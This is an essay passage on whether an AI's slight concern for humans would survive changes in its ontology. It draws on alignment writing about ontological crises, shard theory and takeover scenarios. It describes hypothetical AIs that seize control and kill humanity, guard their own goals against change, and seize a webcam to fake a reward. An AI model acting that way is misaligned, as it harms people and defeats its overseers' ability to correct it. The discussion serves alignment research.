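# Whether an AI's weak concern for humans would survive a change in its concepts

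## How a change of concepts can leave a value without an object

If an AI changes its basic picture of the world, its goals may no longer clearly refer to anything in the new picture. The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated this in 2012 with a robot whose job is to collect the spare change lying around its owner's house. The robot's *world model*, the part of an agent that represents and predicts its environment, contains household objects that obey something like high-school physics, along with some crude psychology for the people and pets. A prankster then replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model is more accurate, but it contains only particles, not coins. The part of the robot that scores outcomes still requires a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it throws an error and the robot crashes.

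The prankster swapped the robot's *ontology*, the set of basic concepts and entities that a world model uses, for another. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. The robot's utility function took its inputs from the old ontology, so after the swap it had none. The robot had learned no reason to stop collecting coins, and the coins, the *referent* of the old concept (the thing in the world that it is about), were still where they had always been. But the utility function was no longer connected to them.

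Collecting change was also a *terminal value* for the robot, something it wanted for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the difference between terminal values and means with orange juice in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who like the taste want the juice terminally, but they want to open the car door only so that they can drive to the shop. If the shop closes, they can easily make a new plan, because they still want juice. An agent can't reconstruct a terminal value in this way, because it doesn't want it for the sake of anything else. A change of ontology therefore causes more trouble for terminal values than for plans.

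Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described the general problem a year before Dai's robot. Suppose programmers give an agent an ontology they understand, O₀, and a utility function that assigns a number to each state of O₀. The agent later comes to believe that a different ontology, O₁, describes its environment better. States of O₁ are not valid inputs to the old function, so the agent cannot rank them and therefore cannot plan. A change of ontology large enough that values stated in the old concepts are no longer clearly defined is an *ontological shift*, and de Blanc called the resulting problem an *ontological crisis*. The paper's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics temperature depends on the movement of atoms, but in a quantum ontology atoms are not clearly defined objects,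 and the new model may not mention them. The agent needs a *translation*, a restatement of the old value in the new ontology. De Blanc tried one method, a mapping from the new states back to the old ones, on a toy world of a few states.

Defining the agent's goal over its own sensory inputs avoids this problem, because those inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about atoms. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the environment, and any signal it receives is only a stand-in for that. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Yudkowsky founded, describes how the approach goes wrong. A powerful agent asked for pictures of diamonds can arrange for something to seize its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. An AI that valued the sight of contented people could presumably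 do the same. So the value has to be about the world itself, which exposes it to changes in how the agent describes the world.

### Learning what a thing is, that it is two things, or that it is nothing

Some ontological shifts do much more damage than others. Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to have as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately precise, so that any problems can't come from the vagueness of human values.

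Suppose the AI starts out with atoms as its most basic objects, then discovers nuclear physics and learns that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons. The common-sense answer is that the atoms it cared about were the ones with six-proton nuclei all along, and that it should carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "rebinding" the utility function and treats a general formula for it as an open problem. Nobody doubts the right answer in this case, but it is difficult to get a machine to arrive at it.

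Once its world model includes neutrons, the AI also finds that its old category of carbon covers two kinds of atom. Most carbon is carbon-12, but some is carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds and is heavier because it has two extra neutrons. The AI's old goal doesn't specify whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because the question had never come up. To answer it, the AI has to decide how much it values an object it had never considered separately, and learning more physics won't settle that. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once one thinks of minds as having parts rather than as indivisible.

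Sometimes a category turns out to match nothing. Rao Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), gives the example of a system whose goal is to locate Pärnpuu's sister, when Pärnpuu has no sister. No translation can recover the referent, because there never was one. Pärnpuu treats such goals as a neighbouring problem and not as part of the main one, which seems right in this case. The boundary is less clear when someone abandons an entire way of thinking. Pärnpuu also describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God and must find new grounds for helping the poor, but may well go on helping them. Dai doubted that loss of faith was a severe case, because it removes the gods but leaves the self, other people and ordinary matter in place.

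An agent may also mistake learning what something consists of for learning that it does not exist. In ancient Greece, Democritus taught that sweetness and colour exist by convention and that in reality there are only atoms and the void. According to Arbital, a person who hears this and concludes that the universe cannot contain love or people has run into an ontology problem. Human desires evolved to respond to the brain's own representation of a person, and they do not respond to a description of atoms.

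Arbital gives a machine version that starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that tests every computable hypothesis about where its inputs come from. In this version, AIXI has the diamond goal and can consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. The real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so the results of the agent's experiments there will not fit any simple atomic world. The simplest hypothesis still open to it is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond *outside* the simulation. It behaves exactly as if it cared only about diamonds made of ontologically basic carbon and assigned the same fixed value to every universe made of quarks.

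Unlike de Blanc's agent, this agent can never give up its original ontology. But its example shows that a value can lose its object without anything crashing. If a utility function returns the same number for every outcome the agent could bring about, that number cancels when the agent compares its options, and the value stops affecting what it does. Dai's robot had only one goal, so its failure was total and easy to see. An AI with many goals could lose one of them in this way, with no obvious failure, and pursue the rest as competently as before. The last point is an inference from these examples, since neither Dai nor de Blanc discussed an agent with a minor goal to lose.

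### Why the shifts would keep coming

Arbital argues that this problem would probably arise well before any revolution in physics. An agent with limited computing power would not model the world atom by atom. It would use something like a set of maps at different levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It would revise these maps whenever it found a way to represent something that was more accurate or took less computation, and it would likely make such a discovery long before one that changed its view of what diamonds are made of. To take an invented example, an AI that predicts a city's traffic or spending might do better with units that cut across individual people, such as habits or households, and stop tracking individual persons. The people and the physics would be the same as before, but the AI's model would contain fewer objects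 of the type "person" for a value to apply to.

Smaller changes in concepts can also raise the question. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI alignment research, presents two cases: an AI that has to extend its concept of mass after learning special relativity, and an AI that has a concept of a hot dog and encounters a new combination of sausage and bread.

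An AI that improves itself would go through such changes repeatedly, since improving its concepts is one of the main ways to improve. De Blanc remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful one. Pärnpuu similarly argues that the problem comes up more often the better an agent learns and the more it learns without supervision. In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that this was not yet a practical matter, because programmers either fixed a system's representations themselves or kept control of the process. That is less true now. In the experiments in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six language models revised themselves, in one case through more than a hundred rounds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a revised improvement process may adopt different preferences or looser standards for accepting the next revision. Developers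 would therefore have to recheck any guarantee after each change.

Repeated shifts in concepts matter because each translation of a value becomes the starting point for the next. If, for illustration, each shift had an independent 1 percent chance of losing the value, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting through a hundred shifts. Real shifts would hardly be independent, since an AI might get better at translating with practice or make the same mistake every time.

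An AI would have a motive to prevent such losses. An agent is more likely to achieve its terminal values if it keeps them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this motive goal-content integrity and expects agents with almost any goals to have it.

The effect of this motive after an ontological shift is less obvious. When someone tries to replace an agent's love of diamonds with a love of rubies, the agent can recognize the change and resist it. When the agent itself has replaced the concept of carbon, it cannot leave the old value alone, because applying that value no longer gives usable answers. It has to choose a successor, and the wish to keep its goals does not determine which successor counts as the same goal. That choice is part of *reflection*, which here means an agent's examination and revision of its own values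 and concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI doing this uses its current preferences, rather than the ones its makers had in mind, to guide its future preferences.

### A trillionth of the resources

So far the value in question has been the agent's whole purpose. The case of a very slight value entered the discussion in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is also worried about AI takeover, objected to the idea that an AI that had taken control would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He put the probability that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, but thought near-certainty was unjustified. Humans care a little about weak creatures getting what they want, and Christiano estimated that humanity would collectively devote far more than a millionth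 of its resources to this. Since humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has been able to observe, it seemed strange to him to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

Christiano used "kindness" to mean a concern for helping existing weak agents get what they want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on that help. Soares thought the word had too many other associations and called a slight concern of this kind *pseudokindness*. Soares also doubted that humans have it. Soares might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same money could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. On this view, people's concern for other creatures is mixed with what people want those creatures to become.

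A pseudokind AI of the sort they discussed would have a *weak value*, a terminal value with a very small share of the agent's total concern. Their usual figure was a trillionth of its resources, and whether that is a lot depends on what the resources are. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives two relevant numbers: a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A trillionth of the Sun's total output works out to roughly 380 terawatts. That is more than four hundred times what eight billion bodies use, but only about a fifth of one percent of the sunlight that now falls on the Earth, too little to keep the planet as it is. A billionth would be about twice the sunlight the Earth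 receives. This fits a remark of Christiano's in the same exchange, agreeing that at a trillionth it matters whether people live on or survive only as stored brain states that someone might run later. At a billionth, Christiano did not think humans had to die at all.

The same fraction of today's resources would not keep even one person alive. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and a trillionth of that is 20 watts, a fifth of what a person needs. So a weak value would matter mainly in an AI that counts the resources it expects to have later. If it expected a trillion stars, a trillionth would be a whole star. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the Earth alone would also delay an AI's expansion, and that a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would need a moving gap to let the light through. They add that an AI would not necessarily spare something just because doing so took few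 resources, since most people do not spare the sugar it would take to keep the nearest anthill well fed.

Soares granted that if an AI cared enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. The disagreement was over that condition, which Soares thought most ways of caring about weak agents' preferences would not meet. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a later post, lists several of the earlier contributions and asks for the best arguments on each side because part of the dispute still seemed unresolved.

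Another participant in the 2023 thread wrote that "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" looks simple, but that "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" might all prove to be confused concepts once one had better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares later took a similar view in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Even if a young AI somehow acquired the right kind of motivation, they mostly would not expect it to survive the AI's reflection and self-modification. Neither source gives a detailed account of how the motivation would be lost. The view that a trillionth is enough depends on the concern keeping the same object when the AI's ontology changes, and a concern that small has very little else in its favour.

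Here, a *faithful translation* is one that keeps living people as the object of the concern. A *careless translation* is one the AI makes with so little effort that avoidable errors remain. For example, it might leave the concern without an object, like the diamond goal in a universe without basic carbon. The AI might also satisfy the translated concern with a *substitute*, something other than living people, such as improved humans, computer emulations of human brains, or stored records of people who once lived. What happens to a slight concern for humans when an AI's concepts change therefore depends on whether the AI translates it at all, how carefully it does so, and what the concern is about afterwards.

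## The view that a capable AI would carry the value over intact

An AI that can form a better picture of the world should also be able to find the things it cares about in that picture. This is the basic reason to expect its values to carry over intact. Nobody seems to have argued this in full for a value that is only a slight concern for humans. Most of the people who supplied the arguments had stronger values in mind, and only Christiano was writing about a slight concern.

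### Judging a translation by the present concern

Suppose an AI cares a little about living people and is considering two ways to translate that concern into a new set of concepts. Under the first, it would continue to leave people enough land and sunlight to live on. Under the second, it would scan everyone, store the data and use the bodies as raw material. The AI has to choose before either translation takes effect, so it chooses by the concern it has now. Since it cares about living people and can foresee that the second translation would leave none, it will reject that one.

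A formal result supports part of this argument. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter concluded in 2016 that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function. Self-modification is dangerous in an agent that judges a future by the utility function it will have by then, because the agent could raise its score by giving itself easier goals.

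The result assumes that the agent can apply its current utility function to the futures it is comparing, but it may be unable to do this after an ontological shift. De Blanc's method would use a mapping f to take each new state s back to the old ontology, where the old utility function u can score it as u(f(s)). But f is already a translation of the value, and an AI that uses one translation to choose among translations may just confirm the one it started with, so the argument as it stands is circular.

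The argument is less circular for an AI that still has its old world model. Dai's robot lost its old model in the prankster's swap, but an AI that revises itself could run both. It could use the new model to predict what would happen under a given translation, then check how the old one would classify the result. A participant in an online discussion of ontological crises suggested that people could do something similar by finding the mental process that made them label things as objects of a certain type, and describing that process in the terms of their new ontology.

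An Earth without living people would fail such a check under almost any version of the old concept. A city of emulated people might pass or fail, because the old concept may never have had to cover emulations, just as the diamond goal had never had to cover carbon-14. So checking against the present concern can probably rule out translations that plainly abandon people, but it can't settle which translation is right when they differ only in cases the concern never covered. This distinction is an inference from how the check would work, and none of these writers makes it.

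The check also requires the AI to leave the old model unchanged while using it. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) studies what happens when a system's changes to itself extend to the standard for judging those changes. In Perrier's algebra, one operator, U, updates the system, and another, D, marks the differences between its parts. If the order in which U and D are applied doesn't affect the result, the update has preserved those differences. If the order does matter, the update has altered them, and it will usually alter any self-description the system builds from them. Perrier concludes that such a system counts as the same system only relative to some structure that the update doesn't change.

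Perrier writes about the identity of a system, but the point seems to apply to values too. If an AI rewrites its test for "still cares about people" in the same step as the concern itself, it has nothing to check the change against unless it first stored a working copy of the old test.

### Heat, and what people are made of

An AI also needs a candidate translation to check, and Yudkowsky has proposed a default. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* explains it with an invented example in which people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, just as someone wants their friends to be happy and not merely seem so. Then scientists discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Someone who pictures vibrating particles gets no feeling of warmth, however fast they move, and may conclude that warmth is an illusion and that the universe contains nothing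 of the kind they valued.

Yudkowsky answers that the moving particles *are* the heat, and that a valuable thing can have parts. Warm water is as warm as it was before the discovery, even if a diagram of particles doesn't evoke the old feelings. A person who can't rewire those feelings can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast-moving particles. The general rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y inherits X's role in the utility function, so someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery should still prefer it afterwards. Yudkowsky also suggests asking what you would have valued if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told you to be upset about it.

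The rule easily gives a faithful translation when applied to people. If an AI learns that a person consists of cells, or of certain patterns of activity in cells, its concern for the person transfers to those cells and patterns. They are where the person is, and looking after them means looking after the person.

The entry includes harder cases. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of fireplaces, they would discover that the word covered two different physical things. Both would keep their value by default, though the discovery might be a reason to reconsider. Or suppose someone had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that warmth was good because of caloric. They should go back to the feeling about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and translate that. It would be silly to look instead for the nearest thing to caloric,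 which might be electricity.

An AI's concern for humans might also include mistaken theories, for example about what makes someone the same person from one year to the next. The AI would then have to decide which parts of its concern were theory and which parts came before the theory. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral theories are worth keeping, and describes several rules that might be reasonable.

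None of this predicts what an AI would do. Yudkowsky calls the principle normative "rather than a descriptive theory" and addresses the argument to a human who is still confused and could be persuaded either way. He grants that an agent that had dropped the value would be just as consistent. An AI might not share the intuitions that make the default attractive, so we need some further reason to expect it to follow the default. One possible reason is that its present concern for humans would act as a check. Another is that people usually follow the default, and present AI systems learn from what people write.

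In April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online post, argued that an intelligent system would probably not stay attached to a narrow goal it picked up in training. On this argument, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have to keep translating between basic physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire. It would have to preserve that idea through large changes in its ontology, and keep wanting paperclips for their own sake after learning that it wanted them by accident. This takes effort, so the AI might lose out to rivals that valued intelligence itself.

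One reader answered that people very easily keep their goals when their concepts change. For example, physics students do not usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another reader replied that loss of faith can change a person's goals a great deal.

The example of the students is good but limited evidence. They learn quantum mechanics in addition to their everyday picture of the world, and they never have to restate their love of painting in terms of quantum states. An AI might work in the same way. In another online discussion, a participant imagined an agent that loves two people, Alice and Bob, and makes plans on the scale of world politics. The agent would find the economy useful to think about and might work to improve it, but only as a means of helping Alice and Bob. If an AI could plan in new concepts and keep valuing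 in old ones, many changes in its concepts would not require it to translate its values. But it would have to keep maintaining the old concepts, which is the burden the 2026 post describes.

The post's argument relies on competition, but an AI that had already taken control might have no rivals left. The post's author calls this the strongest objection and replies that staying in control would still be very hard intellectual work.

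The post also points to a problem for pessimists who expect a powerful AI to go on wanting paperclips through every change in its ontology. They are assuming that the AI can translate values well, and the same skill should work for a concern for humans. The AI may take less care in translating that concern, though, since paperclips would be nearly all it wanted and humans perhaps a trillionth of it.

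### Training that keeps crediting a concept

A value might also have some protection before the AI can think about its values. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, described how this could happen in a 2022 story about an AI trained to value diamonds. Turner made up the details and did not expect advanced AI to arrive in quite this way, but wanted to show that simple, familiar training methods could plausibly produce a lasting goal.

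The AI in the story first learns about the world by predicting large amounts of data and imitating people, which gives it a concept of diamond much like the human one. The developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action. The AI already represents whether a diamond is nearby, so the easiest change for training to make is to connect that representation to the decision to approach. Turner calls the resulting drive a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. The developers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and simulated games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. The diamond drive contributes to every success, so it grows stronger than the AI's other drives.

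As the AI improves its world model during training, it may form new concepts that predict the world better than "diamond" does. Turner argues that these would not replace "diamond" in the AI's drive, because the AI gets its rewards through decisions that use the diamond concept. After every success, training reinforces the use of that concept, but not of rival concepts that played no part in the decision. Turner calls this "job security" for the diamond concept.

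Later, once the AI understands its own training, it begins to protect the value deliberately, a motive Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. It tests updates on sandboxed copies of itself and sets tripwires that restore an earlier version if its values begin to drift. Eventually its drives combine into a single stable utility function, in which diamonds have the largest part. The stored earlier versions would also provide something like the untouched standard that Perrier's argument requires.

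A commenter on the story was not sure that repeated credit would protect the concept. The commenter wrote that the AI's own wish to keep the concept might be the only thing that stops a steady move towards more effective and more alien concepts. Turner agreed that this was possible. If so, the value would be unprotected while the AI revised its concepts without understanding that this could change what it wanted.

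Turner also listed an ontological shift among the story's unsolved problems. The AI may at first believe it is a robot with a body, then discover it is running on many machines in a server farm. It is unclear whether a desire to be near diamonds would still work after that.

Both kinds of protection depend on how strong the value is. Training reinforces the diamond drive in every task, but it might reinforce a slight concern for humans only now and then. The AI in Turner's story picks up a similarly weak desire for human approval. Few of its rewards depend on approval, so the desire never grows much and is active mainly around humans, in situations like those of its early training. The AI goes on to kill everyone. Turner allowed this outcome because the exercise was only about diamonds. Wanting approval is also different from wanting people to get what they want. Still, the training that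 preserves the AI's desire for diamonds leaves its desire for approval with no visible influence on how it treats people.

In the notes, Turner expected a value's strength to vary fairly smoothly with how accurately the developers gave out rewards, except at the low end. There, a drive might be too weak to take part in the AI's reflection or connect to its planning, or it might not exist at all. If there is such a threshold, a concern that falls below it would receive none of the AI's resources, not even a trillionth.

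The outcome also depends on how drives grow. Another commenter expected a drive's weight to increase exponentially with how well it matched the rewards, and Turner thought that fewer drives might then end up in the final utility function. In a hypothetical case where each credit from training doubled a drive's weight, a drive with forty fewer credits than the leading one would have about a trillionth of its weight. If weight were instead proportional to credits, training would have to credit the leading drive a trillion times for each time it credited the weak one. So a concern of about a trillionth could be an ordinary product of training if weight grows exponentially and close to impossible if it grows proportionally.

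An AI's concept of a person may be more likely to survive than its concern for people. An AI that works with people has to predict them constantly, and training would reinforce the concept for its use in those predictions even if the concern contributed nothing. This would help keep something in the AI's world model that the concern could apply to, at least while predicting individual people remained useful.

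### What reflection might do to a quiet value

Soares did not think one could tell from a drive's strength during training what would become of it later. Soares's reply to the story, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, argues that the outcome of reflection is very sensitive to how an AI resolves its internal conflicts. Most people probably could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency could resolve it by caring about distant people as much as those in front of them, or by caring about those in front of them as little as distant people.

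Soares also describes someone who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels a little uneasy about it. We can't tell from the strength of each feeling which one will remain after the person has thought it over.

This second example is more encouraging for weak values than Soares's general conclusion suggests, because the unease is a weak value and may well win. The AI could likewise endorse a slight concern for humans when it reflects, or it could dismiss the concern as an accident of training. If Soares is right about the sensitivity, the size of the concern doesn't determine which of these happens.

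Turner replied that the main argument was straightforward. An AI that decides mostly by asking whether a plan leads to diamonds will not adopt a utility function that produces none, because doing so would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner accepted that reflection was sensitive in some ways and that the question needed much more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions, but did not accept that reflection could remove any value at all for reasons nobody could follow. A drive can be removed if it directly opposes more powerful ones. Drives that only compete for resources can coexist by dividing them, for instance if one comet is better for making diamonds and another for making staples.

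On this account, a weak concern for humans has a fair chance of surviving, because it conflicts with little else that the AI wants and needs only a tiny share of the resources. However, Turner's argument assumed that the diamond drive is strong when the drives reach their agreement. Turner added that the AI will keep a drive only if it is active across many situations, including during reflection.

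Another commenter compared drives that fail this test to the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it. People who have the urge don't usually conclude that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good, and the rest of their mind plans around the urge. An AI might treat its concern for humans the same way if that concern becomes active only when the AI is dealing with a human.

Other commenters on Soares's post looked for evidence in how people have changed as they became richer and better educated. One asked whether humans would stop having children as they grew smarter and more powerful, since evolution gave them a collection of separate urges rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that pets, spending and sex with contraception satisfy some of the same urges. This commenter added that fertility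 below replacement level eventually leads to no descendants. The response was that very few people in rich countries forgo having children for the sake of education.

This evidence suggests that a value can lose much of its practical effect while its meaning stays clear. People who have no children still know what a child is, but their circumstances changed and other things became easier to get. The evidence therefore has little bearing on changes of concept.

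### Asking the people concerned

In all the arguments so far, the AI has to work out for itself what its concern is about. Under Christiano's argument in the 2023 exchange with Soares, it would have much less to work out. Someone who wants to help another creature normally tries something else if the creature really dislikes the help, rather than starting from a theory of what is good for it. Christiano thought most people would consult those they meant to help, notice that they didn't want to be murdered, and so not murder them. Some utilitarians might, without further reflection, "help" people in a way that most would consider as bad as death, but he regarded that as an unusual feature of utilitarians.

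Christiano asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker alien species that they had no reason to kill. The aliens can communicate clearly, and their preferences are about as coherent as human ones. Before the humans arrive, one alien hopes they will let the aliens carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources, because humans seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. Another is certain that the humans will remake alien society in a way that is as bad as murder. Christiano found the second prediction implausible, and thought it misleading to say that only one rare and exact form of caring would avoid such an outcome.

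Christiano's argument seems to apply to changes of ontology, though he was not discussing them. If the AI asks people what they want, they can answer in their own concepts. The AI could then learn that they object to being taken apart, even if it had no settled view of what a person is or what makes a life go well.

Soares objected that people's preferences are not consistent enough for this. They could agree to every step in a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. If the AI granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would still be alive and well after using theirs. A baby can't say whether it wants to grow up. Soares thought that doing right by people would require something like their extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Christiano replied that an AI could respect people's autonomy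 and ordinary preferences without going that far, and that this would be enough to avoid killing everyone. Another participant added that a helper afraid of ruining the aliens' lives can leave them alone.

Soares gives good reasons to doubt that consulting people would lead to a future they would be glad of, but these are much weaker reasons to expect that people would die. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, and put the support for this at one in a thousand or more.

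An AI that consults people still faces part of the translation problem, because it must decide whom to ask, and it must ask before it does anything irreversible. If its new concept of a person included simulations, it might consult a simulated copy and treat the copy's consent as the original's. It might also ask people it had already altered, and they might approve of the alteration. Its concern would therefore still have to apply to the people who are alive now, and it would still have to recognize their objections. Those requirements are probably easier to carry into a new ontology than a full account of human good.

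## The view that a weak value would be translated carelessly

Checking a translation against the present concern and asking people what they want both take thought. While an AI works out what its concern for humans refers to, it can't use the same hardware to design better solar collectors. If the concern is only a trillionth of what the AI wants, translating it correctly is worth only about a trillionth as much as translating the AI's main purpose correctly. On this view, the AI would soon stop thinking about the matter, or never start, and would keep whatever translation it had, losing the concern without ever deciding against humans.

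Nobody seems to have made this argument about translation itself. The nearest version comes from a participant in the online debate over slightly kind AIs, who thought that merely considering how much sunlight to leave for humanity would probably use more of an AI's resources than the sunlight was worth to it. The AI would have to keep using those resources, and would use the most at the start, when humanity is largest relative to the AI. Planning around people would also rule out many mathematical shortcuts, such as setting a quantity to zero or relying on a symmetry. Another participant agreed that the need to save computing power was the main danger.

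These demands come mostly from being kind, and some forms of kindness would demand less than others. A third participant suggested that the simplest form would be strict non-intervention, in which the AI treats people and their surroundings as a closed system. That would take little planning, but the AI would still have to translate its concern into its new concepts to work out what to leave alone.

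### What an hour of thought is worth

The argument rests on a general rule that is older than this debate. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) calls it the resource balance principle in *Rational agents have universal drives*. A rational system shifts resources to the parts where they add most to expected utility, until the last unit given to each part adds the same amount. Omohundro applies the principle to computation, memory storage, work on mathematical theorems and the choice of which concepts get their own words. Economists describe something similar in people as rational inattention, which means ignoring information that isn't worth the effort of taking in.

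The usual way to value information is to compare how well an agent can expect to do with and without it, so information that couldn't change what the agent does is worth nothing. Suppose an AI is 90 percent confident in one translation of its concern for humans and would act on that translation without further thought. Knowing the right translation for certain would prevent a mistake one time in ten, so that certainty is worth at most a tenth as much as the whole concern.

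So the return on thought is proportional to the weight of the value, but the amount of thought need not be. Under Omohundro's principle, an agent compares what the *next* unit of effort would achieve in each use, and the first hour on a neglected question may achieve more than the hundredth hour on a familiar one.

To take an invented example, suppose a value is certain to be lost if the AI gives its translation no thought, and each hour of thought halves the chance of losing it. The AI stops when the benefit of another hour no longer justifies the time. Halving a value's weight then reduces the time spent on it by just one hour. A trillionth is about 40 halvings, so if concern for humans has a trillionth of the weight of the AI's main purpose, it gets about 40 fewer hours. If the AI spends 100 hours on its main purpose, it spends 60 on its concern for humans, and the chance of losing that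 concern is negligible. If it spends 45 hours on its main purpose, the concern gets 5, and the chance of loss is about 3 percent. If it spends 40 or fewer, the concern gets no thought and is certain to be lost.

The result changes under other assumptions. If a translation were useless until the AI had put in a thousand hours, the AI would do either all of the work or none of it. The difficulty of the shift also matters. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is a group of problems that vary widely in difficulty. Some new theories only break the old objects into smaller parts, while others are *incommensurable* with the old theory, meaning that the two share no terms in which to compare them. A little thought might be enough for the first kind of change but far too little for the second.

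An AI also has a reason to be careful about all its values at once. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that a system that subtly changes its own goals may behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to think hard before they modify themselves, to study their own design in detail and to state their goals explicitly. An AI that had written out all its goals would at least have an entry for humans. However, it would also judge how bad a mistake was by its present standards, and by those standards losing the concern for humans is a trillionth as bad as losing everything. The AI might check that the entry was there without looking closely at what it meant.

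### A goal that counts only fundamental atoms

The diamond-seeking version of AIXI, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, is an extreme case of a value that stops referring to anything. In its world model, each atom is an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that are bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. To choose an action, the agent averages this count over the universes it thinks possible, weighting each by its probability.

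Quarks and quantum fields contain no type-6 objects, so the agent counts none of the diamonds in the real universe and acts as if all universes made of quarks were equally good.

A weak concern for humans that lost its object would presumably drop out of an AI's decisions in the same way. Let S(x) be the value of an outcome x to the AI's strong goals, H(x) its value to the translated concern for humans, and w the weight of that concern. The AI prefers outcome a to outcome b if

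S(a) − S(b) + w[H(a) − H(b)]

is greater than zero. If H finds nothing to count in the new ontology, the bracket is always zero, and the size of w makes no difference.

AIXI-atomic keeps trying to make diamonds in the few unlikely universes where its goal still applies, because it has no other goal. An AI with other, stronger goals would probably not pursue a weak one this way. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that the universe contained people of the kind its old concept described, it would multiply that chance by a weight of a trillionth, and its strong goals would settle practically every decision. It also wouldn't get the error message that Dai's robot got, because a count of zero is a valid result.

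Once an AI's concern no longer applies to people, the small amount of resources needed to spare them gives it no reason to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares an AI that has surrounded the Sun with collectors to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion. Leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the AI's energy income by about 4.5 ten-billionths. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77, which he could easily afford but wouldn't hand over without a reason. Yudkowsky was answering people who expected the size of the solar system to protect humanity from an AI that didn't care about humans, but his argument would apply equally to an AI that had once cared about them and whose concern no longer applied to them.

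An AI might not lose a value so completely. A commenter on Arbital's entry thought the problem came from the diamond example, which leads people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. An AI that had *learned* what a programmer is could presumably use the same method to find programmers under a new theory of physics. More likely, the commenter thought, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics. Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and reported that Nick Bostrom seemed to have had the same response independently. But the commenter also agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the world at all was a real problem.

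Current AI systems learn most of their concepts, so the objection applies to them, and AIXI-atomic is probably a poor guide to how they would fail. If the reader is right, an AI would also do much of the translation in the course of learning the new theory.

### One map for all values

The view that a weak value would be translated carelessly assumes that an AI translates each value separately and puts more effort into those with more weight. De Blanc's method instead translates the utility function as a whole, and the effort doesn't depend on the weight of each value.

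De Blanc considers world models with a limited number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends only on that new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old ontology O₀ and the new ontology O₁ each have their own tables, marked with the same subscripts.

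The map φ (phi) from new states to old ones may divide a new state among several old states, for instance by giving two of them a probability of one half each. If U is the old utility function, the new function U∘φ gives each new state the average utility of its corresponding old states, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

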